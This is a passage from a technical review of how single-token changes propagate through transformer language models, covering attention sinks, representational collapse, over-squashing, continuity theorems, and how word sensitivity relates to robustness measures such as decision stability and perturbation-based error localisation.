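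Conti and colleagues used nearest-neighbour swaps, which are closer to real edits. For each of 500 film reviews, they selected the five tokens whose replacement moved the embeddings least, then measured the distance between the original and altered reviews at each of the twelve layers of their fine-tuned BERT. The average distance and its variance grew with depth until the last layer, where the distance fell. They attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task. That is plausible, since swapping a comma or a number rarely changes whether a review is positive.

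Some of the growth in these absolute distances could come from longer vectors, but this is less likely than in GPT-2 because BERT normalises its vectors after each layer, which stops their length from building up along the residual stream. The selection of swaps is a more serious problem. These swaps had the smallest initial distances, so the growth factor for a typical swap may be smaller.

Conti and colleagues also found that replacing rare tokens moved the embeddings further than replacing common ones. They grouped tokens into ten frequency bands and used up to 50 sentences for each. But they measured this shift at the embedding layer, where only the replaced token's row differs. The result therefore shows that rare tokens are further from their nearest neighbours, not that the network amplifies changes to rare words.

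They also looked up the vocabulary token closest to each hidden vector. In one review, the vector for "ashamed" stayed closest to "ashamed" through layer 9. From layer 10 on, the closest token was a marker that separates texts. By then the vector no longer resembled the word's input embedding, though it could still encode the word in another form.

### Corrupting many tokens at once

Chan and colleagues studied larger perturbations in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. They altered 5% to 50% of each Wikipedia passage with random characters, typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms or shuffled tokens. Even at 5%, a 128-token passage has about six changed tokens, so their results do not measure the effect of changing a single token.

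In GPT-2, the similarity between hidden vectors for clean and corrupted text generally fell as the corruption increased. The similarity measure, CKA, ignores the overall length of the vectors, so growth in length cannot explain the fall. Typos and random characters gave the lowest similarity, but they also change how the text splits into tokens, so part of the apparent effect comes from comparing vectors for different pieces of text.

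A comparison that edited the same positions in two ways is more informative about single tokens. At each position, the HotFlip attack used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them all and kept the one that most increased the model's prediction loss. The control put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 5.38 under the attack and to 4.81 with random tokens. The attack was also more damaging than random replacement in the other five models.

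The loss covers every token in the altered text, including the replacements, so it rises partly because the replacements are hard to predict. Still, the choice of token clearly matters as well as the position. An average over random replacements would underestimate the largest effect a real token can have.

Results from the GPT-2 and Qwen models also show that the size of a change in a model's representations is a poor guide to its effect on output. Chan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring hidden vectors vary. Random token substitution changed it more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, yet at 30% corruption, loss rose by about 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models. The two families use different tokenisers, so their losses are only roughly comparable.

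### Attention sinks

A disturbance can grow with depth and still affect only part of a text. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and found that, in Gemma 7B, the change spread much further when they removed the start-of-text marker. They attribute this to the marker being an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning.

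Sinks form partly because the softmax forces the attention weights to add up to one, so a token must attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that the first token is a convenient place for this attention because causal masking makes it visible to every other token. Masking also prevents later tokens from changing the first token's representation, so attention to it carries no information about a change later in the text.

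Suppose a token attends equally to 100 tokens, giving each a weight of 0.01. If the first token instead acts as a sink and takes 80% of the attention, each of the others gets about 0.002. A small change to one of them then has about a fifth of its former effect. If the change has to pass through an intermediate token in another layer, the sink weakens it twice, to about a twenty-fifth.

Sinks give much less protection against a change that redirects attention than against a small change. The sink divides the effect of a small change by five. But to get half of the attention, the changed token needs a score 6.2 above the others with the sink, compared with 4.6 without it.

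One attention head in Gemma 7B shows that trained attention can be insensitive to most token changes and still respond strongly to a particular one. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Replacing the apostrophe with another token would therefore shift the head's attention to the start marker and remove nearly all of its output.

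Barbero and colleagues do not say whether they divided the Gemma distances by the length of the hidden vectors, which matters because removing the marker also changes those lengths. Removal may damage the model in other ways. In small models that they trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the wider spread in Gemma could therefore come from running the model on a kind of input it never learned to handle.

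The paper's training runs offer a better comparison. With attention limited to tokens from the same document, a model trained without a start marker had attention sinks in 28% of its heads, while one trained with a fixed marker had them in 91%. Both had a loss of 2.67. Making the same one-word change to both models' input would test the effect of sinks without disabling either model.

Attention sinks are more common in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, even though their losses were similar. These patterns fit the idea that models learn sinks to limit the mixing of information, but they do not show that this is why sinks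 form.

### Representational collapse

Context length matters as well as depth, because attention is spread over more tokens in a longer text. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that under some conditions two different prompts produce almost the same vector at the last position, an effect they call representational collapse.

Their theorem compares a text that ends in token a with the same text followed by another a. If r is the final vector at the last position, then

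$$\|r(t_1,\dots,t_{n-1},a) - r(t_1,\dots,t_{n-1},a,a)\| \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The theorem assumes that token vectors are bounded and that the effect of position on the attention scores fades with distance.

The argument applies to the last token, one layer at a time. With equal attention, the token a has a weight of 1/n in the first text, and its two copies have a total weight of 2/(n + 1) in the second. These weights are 0.010 and 0.020 at n = 100, but 0.001 and 0.002 at n = 1,000, so the attention outputs converge as n grows. The residual connection adds the same embedding to both outputs because both texts end in the same token. The two vectors are therefore almost equal when they enter the next layer, where the same argument applies.

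This argument fails if the last token is replaced with a different one, because the residual connection then adds a different embedding for each text, and the difference does not shrink as the text grows. Lee nevertheless describes the theorem as covering two texts that differ only in their last token. The 2024 paper's informal summary invites this reading, but its appendix explains why the proof needs the repetition.

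The theorem is also compatible with injectivity, because the two last vectors can differ in exact arithmetic even when the distance between them is smaller than a computer's rounding error.

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B strings of ones, with and without an extra one at the end, and recorded the largest difference in any coordinate between the two last-layer vectors. The difference shrank as the strings grew longer, and at about 50 digits it was already close to the limit of numerical precision. With random digits, it still tended to fall, but more slowly. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

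This measure is absolute, and the two prompts have different numbers of tokens, so the results do not give a word sensitivity. A string of identical digits is also an extreme case, because if every value vector is the same, their average is the same for any length, and only position can indicate how many there are.

A behavioural test in the same paper is closer to a substitution. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 (2024) for the last digit of a string of ones ending in zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. A hint to check carefully also helped considerably, so the model could still find the zero in at least some of the prompts it would otherwise have failed.

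### Over-squashing

The same paper relates these failures to over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. Over-squashing means that when many sources feed into one fixed-size vector, each may have little influence on it. In a causal transformer, the vector at the last position has to summarise the whole text.

A change to token i can reach the last position by many paths. At each layer it either stays at its current position, through the residual connection, or moves to a later one through attention. For L layers, the bound adds up the contributions of all these paths:

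$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C\sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha_{jk}=\frac{\alpha_{jk}}{\beta}+\mathbf 1_{j=k}.$$

Here y_n is the final vector at the last position, α_jk is the attention from token j to token k, and β stands for the effect of normalisation. The constant C covers the rest of the network. The indicator **1** adds 1 when the information stays in place.

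Early tokens have more paths to the end, and Barbero and colleagues use this to explain why Gemini copied the first digit more reliably than the last. But the weight of the paths matters as well as their number. Take two layers, 100 tokens, β = 1 and equal attention to all visible tokens:

| Position of the changed token | Number of paths | Total weight of the paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.072 |
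| 50 | 51 | 0.027 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.020 |

The last token has only one path, but the residual connection carries it through both layers almost unchanged. Among the other tokens, the first has the largest total. Trained models distribute attention very unequally, and the paper suggests that they learn to favour recent tokens, which would raise the figures for tokens near the end.

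For very deep networks, the paper derives a limit in which the last vector depends only on the first token, assuming identical attention in every layer and particular values for the normalisation constants. The upper bounds on the influence of all other tokens tend to zero, so their influence vanishes. The bound for the first token tends to 1, but an upper bound does not prove that the token has any influence.

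A more basic limitation is that the bound treats the attention weights as independent of the input, so it includes only the change in a token's value and leaves out the changes in its query and key. The derivative of a real network can therefore exceed it. In Kim and colleagues' example with the three numbers 0, 10 and −10, the full derivative at zero is 67. The value contributes 1/3 of that total, and the shift in attention contributes the rest.

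The later paper on attention sinks extended the bound to several heads by adding up their attention weights, which it still treated as fixed. Barbero and colleagues inferred from this bound that larger models should need stronger sinks. The bound grows with the number of layers and heads, but a model with a larger upper bound is not necessarily more sensitive. The measurements on Llama 3.1 are better evidence for the trend than the bound is.

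### Continuity in long inputs

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a stronger result that covers real substitutions and allows attention to change. Fix a transformer with causal masking and position vectors of bounded length. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for texts of any length n:

- if two texts end in the same token and differ in at most δn positions,
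- then no next token's probability differs between them by more than ε.

Changing one token in a text of n tokens alters a fraction 1/n of the text, which is below δ once n exceeds 1/δ. So in a long enough text, replacing any single token before the last changes the prediction by at most ε. The last token is an exception because its embedding reaches the output through the residual connection. This exception may matter little in chat prompts, which often end with the same formatting marker whatever the user wrote.

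The proof relies on the same kind of limit on attention weights as the theorem of Veličković and colleagues. In a fixed model, a token that can attend to j tokens places at most eˢ/j of its attention on any one of them, where s is the largest possible difference between scores. Changing the text can change the weights, but only within this limit.

Causal masking complicates the argument because early tokens have few others to attend to. Changing the first token may alter many of the vectors just after it, and these can then affect later positions in the next layer. Pasten and colleagues show that the altered vectors still make up a small share of a long enough text at every layer.

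The theorem gives no value for δ, but a crude calculation suggests how small it could be. If s is 5.8, the average spread of scores in Gemma 7B, then eˢ is about 330, so one token's share of attention is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after position 3,300. If all 3,300 earlier vectors have changed, their combined share in the second layer is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after about 11 million tokens. Real models should respond far less than this worst case allows, but the theorem alone does not show how they behave at the context lengths people use.

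Pasten and colleagues tested several models on a string of 190 zeros. They changed a set share of the zeros, chosen at random, to ones, leaving the last digit alone, and checked whether the most likely next digit was still zero. Changing one digit never altered the prediction in 100 attempts for each model, and changing nine altered it in hardly any model.

This is weak evidence of a limitation, because zero is still a sensible prediction after 189 zeros and a single one. The test also records only the model's top choice, and the probability of a one could have risen considerably without changing that choice.

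Changes near the end of the string consistently altered the prediction most often, those in the middle less often, and those at the start hardly ever. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the number of paths, and it supports the idea that trained models favour recent tokens. It also differs from the measurements of geometric influence, where the first token was among the most influential. But here an instruction preceded the digits, so the first digit was not the first token.

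Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the text length (about 5.2 for 190 tokens) made the models much more sensitive. This is consistent with the idea that limited scores cause the insensitivity, but such a large change to a trained model could also make its predictions less stable for other reasons.

A second test used a one-token change that should alter the answer. Each of 100 Python functions appeared in a correct version and in one with a syntax error, such as "for" in place of "=". The models had to reply 1 for correct code and 0 otherwise. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer between versions in 21% of cases, and phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models changed their answers more often than smaller ones. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases.

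Prompt length may not be the cause of these failures. A model that cannot recognise a syntax error would give the same answer to both versions of even a ten-token program. To show an effect of length, an experiment would have to keep the function the same and add irrelevant text around it. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Continuity also limits which patterns a model can learn. If a model continuing an endless string of 0s always gives 0 a higher probability than 1 by some fixed margin, it cannot also learn a string in which the 1s become ever rarer. Just before each new 1, the text is too similar to a string of 0s for the prediction to change. In tests on repeating patterns such as 0001, Llama 2 7B failed when the 1s were too far apart, though it could handle wider gaps when the prompt contained more repetitions.

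### Fixed and moving attention

None of these results contradicts the theorem about random attention. That theorem lets the embedding dimension grow with the length of the text, while the continuity theorem fixes the model and lets only the text length grow. The path-sum bound holds attention fixed when a token changes, whereas the high-sensitivity proof relies on attention shifting toward the changed token.

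A single attention row shows how the accounts fit together. Suppose all n tokens start with a score of 0, and a substitution raises the score of one of them to 10:

| Text length n | Weight if attention stays fixed | Weight if attention can move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.688 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.180 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.022 |

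With fixed attention, the changed token's influence falls as 1/n from the start. With moving attention, it stays nearly level up to about 1,000 tokens, then falls, as the continuity theorem requires. The length at which the decline starts grows exponentially with the score. The widest spread of scores in Gemma 7B is 33, and a substitution that could use all of it would keep its influence at any practical text length.

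To find out which account describes a trained model, one would have to measure the same substitution at many lengths, with attention both free and fixed:

1. Choose a sentence in which replacing one token by another changes the correct answer to a question.
2. Surround it with irrelevant text to make prompts of, say, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens. Put the question at the end, and keep the distance from the changed token to the end the same.
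3. Run the original prompt and save the attention weights of every head in every layer.
4. Run the altered prompt normally and record the relative change in the last position's vector at each layer.
5. Run the altered prompt again with the saved attention weights in place of its own, and record the same change.

If the two runs of the altered prompt agree and the change shrinks with length in both, the path-sum account is right for that substitution. If the change stays level in the normal run but shrinks when attention is fixed, the model keeps its sensitivity by moving attention. If the change shrinks in both runs but starts to shrink later in the normal one, that would match the table and show the length at which the limit on attention scores begins to matter.

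The same prompts should also include a harmless replacement, such as a synonym, because a model that responds equally to both replacements has not picked out the word that matters. A search over vectors Δ at the same position would add a third comparison. If the best vector still had a large effect at 500,000 tokens but every real token tested had lost its effect, this would show that attention can still respond at that length but that those tokens do not trigger the response.

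## How sensitivity differs from robustness

Replacing one token can move a representation far without changing the model's answer, or move it slightly and change the answer. Word sensitivity measures only how far a representation map's output moves at a particular text, so a researcher can compute it with random weights, no labels and no task. Measuring the robustness of a trained model on a task requires a correct answer for each text, a set of edits and a rule for converting the model's output into an answer. Robustness therefore depends on the training data, the readout and the margin as well as the representation.

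Bombari and Mondelli make the same distinction between their definition and earlier research on adversarial attacks, which studies trained models and so depends implicitly on the training set. They add that researchers usually treat sensitivity as a fault to reduce, but a language model needs it to capture the role of single words in a long text.

### The part of a change that reaches the answer

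Suppose a text has a representation φ(X) of norm 10, and a readout w of norm 1 turns it into the score f(X) = w·φ(X). A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". This text scores 0.3, so its margin is 0.3.

One edit moves the representation by a distance of 10 at right angles to w. The relative change is 1, but the score stays at 0.3 and the answer stays "yes". Another edit moves the representation by only 0.5, in the direction opposite to w. The relative change is 0.05, but the score falls to −0.2 and the answer becomes "no".

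Only the component of the change along w affects the score. If the representation has 768 dimensions, a change of length 10 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.36. Such a change would flip this answer about one time in five.

### Four combinations

High or low sensitivity can go with robust or fragile behaviour:

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | Map that keeps only the first embedding, with a readout for the text's language | The same map, with a badly fitted readout for the reviewer's verdict |
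| Low sensitivity | Random fully connected layer, with far more tokens per text than training texts | The same layer, with far more training texts than tokens per text |

The map that keeps only the first embedding has a word sensitivity of 1. With the film-review classifier's embeddings, changing the first word from "good" to "bad" moves the map's output by 85% of the output's length. A readout that identifies English can still give the same answer if both words have a similar component along the readout's direction. Suppose instead that the readout predicts the reviewer's verdict, and that training has left "great" on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Replacing "good" with "great" then flips the predicted verdict, although the reviewer still likes the film.

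The random fully connected layer has the same sensitivity in both cells because its sensitivity does not depend on the data used to train the readout. Its predictions are robust when the texts are long and the training set is small, but with many more training texts, a small change aimed at the readout may flip the answer.

A stable answer is correct only if the edit preserves the meaning. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a task in which a model receives the links of a star-shaped graph in random order, along with the start node and the node at the end of one of its D arms, and has to write out that arm. Changing the end node, a single token, changes the whole answer, but standard models that generate text from left to right chose the correct arm no more often than chance, 1/D. A model that ignores the end node gives the same answer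 when that token changes, but the answer is usually wrong.

The 2025 experiments gave little support to Frydenlund's earlier conjecture that the task is hard to learn because it depends on a single token. Hiding or replacing some of the answer's tokens during training made the task learnable on small graphs, even though the right answer still depended on the end node. Frydenlund's explanation is that ordinary training lets the model copy each later node from the list of links, so only the first choice teaches it to search.

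### When low sensitivity guarantees a stable answer

The score cannot change by more than the length of the readout times the distance the representation moves. No permitted change to one token can therefore flip the answer if

$$\|w\|\;\mathcal S_\varphi(X)\;\|\varphi(X)\| < |f(X)|.$$

In the example, the word sensitivity would have to be below 0.03. If there are more than two possible answers, the condition must hold for the top answer a against every other answer b. In each case, w is replaced by w_a − w_b, and |f(X)| is replaced by the gap between the logits of a and b.

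If the readout has no constant offset, dividing both sides by ‖w‖‖φ(X)‖ gives a simpler condition,

$$\mathcal S_\varphi(X) < |\cos\theta|,$$

where θ is the angle between the readout and the representation. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, a sensitivity bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing. This rules out the bounds of 14 and 3 calculated earlier for an attention layer. It also rules out Bombari and Mondelli's random attention layer, whose estimated sensitivity stayed above 1.

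Low sensitivity is often not low enough to ensure robustness. The identity map has a sensitivity of 0.1 for a text of 100 tokens, so the readout must have a cosine above 0.1 with a vector of 76,800 numbers. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.0036 with that vector. Training aligns the readout better, but fitting many texts at once limits its alignment with any one of them. For the random fully connected layer, the bounds guarantee a cosine of only about 1/√N after training on N texts, while the sensitivity is about 1/√n for a text of n tokens, ignoring constants. With 25,000 training texts of 400 tokens each, the guaranteed cosine is about 0.006 and the sensitivity is about 0.05, so the bounds do not guarantee robustness.

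The condition is strict because it assumes that the edit that moves the representation furthest also moves it directly against the readout, and few edits do both. Bounds on the influence of a single input can also be misleading about what models learn. Hahn and Rofin point out that such a bound makes even copying the first bit of a long string look difficult, although transformers learn it well.

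A search for the largest movement cannot provide the guarantee either, because it gives only a lower bound on 𝒮. Searching for the vector Δ that lowers the score most is more useful because it tests the trained model's answer directly.

### How much movement an answer tolerates

Instead of asking how far an edit moves the representation, one can ask how far the representation would have to move to change the prediction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of this kind, the Token Constraint Bound. It applies to the final hidden vector h, from which the model computes the logits Wh and the next-token probabilities o. If w_i is the row of W for token i, the bound is

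$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2}}, \qquad \mu=\sum_j o_j w_j.$$

J is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to h. To first order, moving h by less than δ_TCB changes the vector of probabilities by less than ε in Euclidean length. δ_TCB is small when the rows for likely tokens are far from the probability-weighted average row μ.

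Liu and colleagues present it as the distance h can move before the top prediction significantly changes, but the formula limits the change in the whole distribution. A case with only two possible tokens shows the difference. If their rows are a distance of 1 apart and ε = 1, the setting in the paper's experiments, the results are:

| Probability of the top token | Token Constraint Bound | Actual distance to a tie |
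|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 4.6 |

At a probability of 0.5, even a tiny movement can change the top token, yet the bound is 2.8. At 0.99, the bound is about fifteen times too large because it extends a nearly flat slope far beyond the region where the slope is accurate. A tolerance of ε = 1 is also very loose, since two probability distributions can never be more than 1.41 apart. It would allow the top token's probability to fall from 1 to 0.3.

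For the final vector, there is no need for an approximation. If k is the top token and z_j is the logit of token j, the exact distance to the nearest change of prediction is

$$\min_{j\ne k}\frac{z_k-z_j}{\|w_k-w_j\|}.$$

The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit this criticism. Over 309 varied prompts, the Token Constraint Bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, 1/Σo_i², and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. Predictions with a smaller gap tended to score as more stable. A flat distribution over many tokens changes little as a whole when h moves slightly, even if that move changes the top token. Over 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the logit gap was 0.62, so the bound is more informative for those predictions.

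The same paper also gives an example of predictions that are stable but wrong. With one set of worked examples, the model always solved a school mathematics problem, and the bound was 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question reduced accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. Removing the worked examples and telling the model to break the problem down algebraically also gave zero accuracy, but the bound was about 49,450, so the wrong prediction would survive almost any small disturbance of h.

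Liu and colleagues also used the bound to choose prompts. Choosing for both accuracy and a high bound gave an average accuracy of 0.72 and a worst-case accuracy of 0.65 under altered prompts. Choosing prompts that made the correct answer as probable as possible gave 0.70 and 0.40. This suggests the bound is useful for ranking prompts, even if its value is not a real distance to a different answer.

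### Noise in the embeddings

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, start from the input and measure the effect on each token that the model has written. They take a finished response, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the response, and recompute the probability of every response token. After 20 draws of noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001, the score of token x_t is the variance of its log-probability:

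$$\mathrm{Pert}(x_t)=\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon\big[\log \Pr(x_t\mid H_{1:t-1}+\varepsilon)\big]\approx\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_H\log \Pr(x_t\mid H_{1:t-1})\|^2.$$

H contains the original embeddings. The approximation on the right holds for small noise, so the score is essentially a squared derivative. The score can also be read as the risk of a drop in log-probability. If the log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls by 0.1 or more in about 16% of draws, compared with about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.05.

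In a logic puzzle about players swapping positions on a football team, the model wrote "left" where the correct answer was "right". The probability of "left" was 0.773, and it fell to 0.696 in a version perturbed with noise. The probability of "At", the first word of a later sentence, was only 0.252 but barely changed, falling to 0.248. It was low because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Judging by probability alone would make "At" seem the more likely error, but the larger drop under noise correctly identifies "left".

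Wen and colleagues then took 300 incorrect responses to mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked whether the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps with the highest scores:

| Score | Share of first wrong steps found |
|---|---|
| Low token probability | 0.19 |
| Noise in the model's weights | 0.27 |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 0.40 |
| One adversarial step in the embeddings | 0.45 |

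The adversarial version shifts every embedding slightly in the direction that makes the whole response less likely. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, the advantage over token probability was smaller with the newer model gpt-oss-20b. Random noise scored 0.26 and the adversarial step scored 0.32, compared with 0.21 for token probability.

To find correct steps that could have gone wrong, the researchers regenerated each flagged step ten times from the text before it. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step in the top 10% went wrong in 27% of regenerations when steps were selected using random noise, 31% using an adversarial perturbation and 22% using token probability. The margin of error was about 5 points, so only the adversarial perturbation was clearly better than token probability.

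These scores measure how much a trained model's predictions change under a disturbance, which is closer to robustness than how far a hidden vector moves. But they don't identify which input token is responsible, because every embedding changes at once. They rank steps within one response and can't be compared across responses. A model can also repeat a false fact consistently under disturbance, and the scores were worse at detecting false statements in biographies than a method that compares several sampled answers.

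### Stable decisions and stable probabilities

Robustness has more than one definition, even for a single trained model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, separates the stability of a model's decision from the stability of its probabilities. Let h(x) be the decision for text x, and let 𝓑(x) be the set of texts that permitted edits can produce from it. Decision robustness is

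$$R_{\mathrm{class}} = \mathbb E_x\Big[1-\sup_{x'\in\mathcal B(x)}\mathbf 1\{h(x)\ne h(x')\}\Big],$$

the share of texts whose decision no permitted edit can change. The other quantity, R_stab, compares the next-token distributions for x and x′ at every step of a fixed reference answer. It averages their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance-like measure between 0 and 1, takes the worst permitted edit and subtracts the result from 1.

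An edit can flip a model's decision while barely changing its probabilities, or change the probabilities substantially without flipping the decision, even when the answer is one token. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The decision flips, although the divergence is only 0.0003. If another edit changes them from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.21, but the decision stays the same.

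Averaging over steps can hide even a complete reversal. If one decisive word in a 100-token answer changes with certainty and the other steps stay the same, R_stab for that text is still 0.99. The value also depends on the reference answer and how the model produced it, so Maloyan insists on choosing one procedure before comparing models.

Decision robustness supports a guarantee about harm. Let V be the probability that an attack produces an undesirable output. If the attack uses only permitted edits and the model never produces such outputs on unaltered texts, then

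$$V \le 1-R_{\mathrm{class}}.$$

Every successful attack must change a decision, and some permitted edit can do so for a share 1 − R_class of texts, so V is at most 1 − R_class. If the model already gives undesirable outputs on a fraction β of unaltered texts, the bound becomes 1 − R_class + β. With R_class = 0.9 and β = 0.05, V is at most 0.15. The bound does not cover attacks that go beyond the permitted edits, such as inserting a new passage of instructions. Maloyan leaves open whether a similar bound follows from R_stab.

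R_class doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 1. It is also easy to overestimate, because a tester who tries only some of the permitted edits may miss one that changes the decision.

The thesis also shows that if the first stage of a system gives exactly the same output for a text and its edited versions, every later deterministic stage will too. A spelling corrector that turns "smlie" back into "smile" therefore protects all later stages from that typo. The argument does not apply when the first stage is a transformer's representation map, because two different prompts almost never have exactly the same final vector. A later stage may amplify the difference between the two vectors, however small it is.

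### Evidence that they move together

In practice, lower sensitivity often accompanies better robustness. In the HotFlip comparison by Chan and colleagues, the attack damaged GPT-2's predictions more than random tokens did, and it also changed the model's hidden vectors more. Two other papers compare models that differ in sensitivity.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) added noise to one token at a time and recorded the share of tokens for which this flipped the predicted label. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the share was 0.15 for an LSTM and 0.002 for a RoBERTa transformer trained from scratch. On pairs of Quora questions, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for the transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found no such advantage for transformers on film reviews, so the difference may depend on the task or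 the measurement method.

Their measure records changes in the label, whereas word sensitivity measures movement in the representation. It is a simple test of robustness to noise, except that it does not check whether the original label was right. The noise had a variance of 15 in each coordinate, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' test, though a variance of 4 gave similar results.

The paper's evidence on robustness comes from images, with small patches treated as tokens. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding noise to a patch changed the prediction for 0.5% and 0.1% of patches in two transformers, and for 8% and 37% in two convolutional networks. The transformers were also more accurate under almost all of 14 kinds of corruption, including blur and simulated weather. Training a transformer to be less sensitive further improved its accuracy, mainly on images with noise or blur.

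Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a link for functions of bits. Let S_max be the largest number of single-bit flips that change the output at any one input. Keep each bit with probability ρ and redraw it at random otherwise. Then

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne f(x')]\le\tfrac12\big(1-\rho^{\,S_{\max}^2}\big).$$

At ρ = 0.9, the bound is exact for a function of one bit, at 0.05. For S_max = 5 it is 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. For a majority vote of 101 bits, S_max is 51 and the bound is nearly 0.5, although the noise changes the result only about 14% of the time. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only when very few bits matter at every input.

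Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, studied language models under changes in tokenisation that leave the text unchanged. A tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows others. "Revolution" might be a single token or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The correct answer is the same under either split because the characters are the same.

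A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on questions about the letters in words reached 94% accuracy with standard tokenisation, but a search for harmful ways to split the same questions into tokens reduced this to 6.1%. When the model was fine-tuned on random splits, sampled uniformly from the possible ones, the search reduced accuracy only to 69.6%. When the test questions were split at random, the standard model's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, while models trained with enough random splitting lost little accuracy or even gained some.

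Steger and colleagues then measured distances between representations inside the models. For each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens, they scaled the representations of 50 alternative splits to length 1 and compared them. The average distance was smaller in the models trained on random splits. These distances measure relative movement under edits that ought not to matter, but they are not word sensitivities, because the edits change the number of tokens.

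### Whether lower sensitivity is the cause

Neither paper isolates sensitivity as the cause of robustness. Transformers and convolutional networks also differ in many other ways. The training experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues is stronger because it keeps the architecture fixed, but it trains the model on noisy images and rewards it for giving the same output. That could teach the model to handle corrupted images directly, with lower sensitivity as a by-product. The larger gains on noise and blur are consistent with this.

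One of the researchers' smaller experiments shows how an insensitive model can fail. They built sequences in which three copies of one token reliably indicated the label, and so did a narrow majority among five other tokens. A model that relies on the copies never changes its answer when one token changes, because two copies remain. A model that relies on the majority changes its answer for 29% of tokens. The trained attention layer relied on the copies, as its bias toward low sensitivity would predict, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced all three copies with the token for the opposite label.

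In the tokenisation study, training with random splitting changes the whole model, including how it turns representations into answers. The paper's theoretical bound grows with the norms of the weights and the square root of the number of extra splits, so it is lower for random splitting only if that training makes the norms smaller.

Other results suggest that the representation is only part of the explanation. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which studied models trained only on standard splits, reports that both base and instruction-tuned models recover the meaning of unusually split text, but only the instruction-tuned ones continue it fluently. Steger and colleagues also improved robustness without changing any weights, by randomly splitting the solved examples given to the model. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was given ten examples with standard splits, randomly splitting the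 question lowered its accuracy on the letter questions from 83.9% to 70.3%. With randomly split examples, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 81.8%.

A more direct test would freeze the representations of both fine-tuned models and train a new readout for each, using only standard splits. If the model with smaller internal distances remained more robust, its representation would account for at least part of the advantage. If the gap disappeared, the original advantage must have come mainly from the readout.

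Another option is to train a model to reduce the distances themselves, then test it on kinds of edit not seen in training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) notes that a few studies have used the alignment of representations as a training goal, but that most research on sensitivity measures only behaviour. Any such experiment should also include edits that change the right answer, because training that brings all edited texts closer together could make a model ignore the word "not" as well as typos.

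### What to report

A figure for word sensitivity needs the following details:

- the model, the layer, and whether the weights are random or trained
- the texts and their length in tokens
- the output rows included in the norm
- the size of Δ relative to the token's embedding, and whether the altered embedding belongs to a real token
- whether the figure is an estimate from a search, a proven upper bound or a first-order approximation
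- the distance moved and the original length, as well as their ratio.

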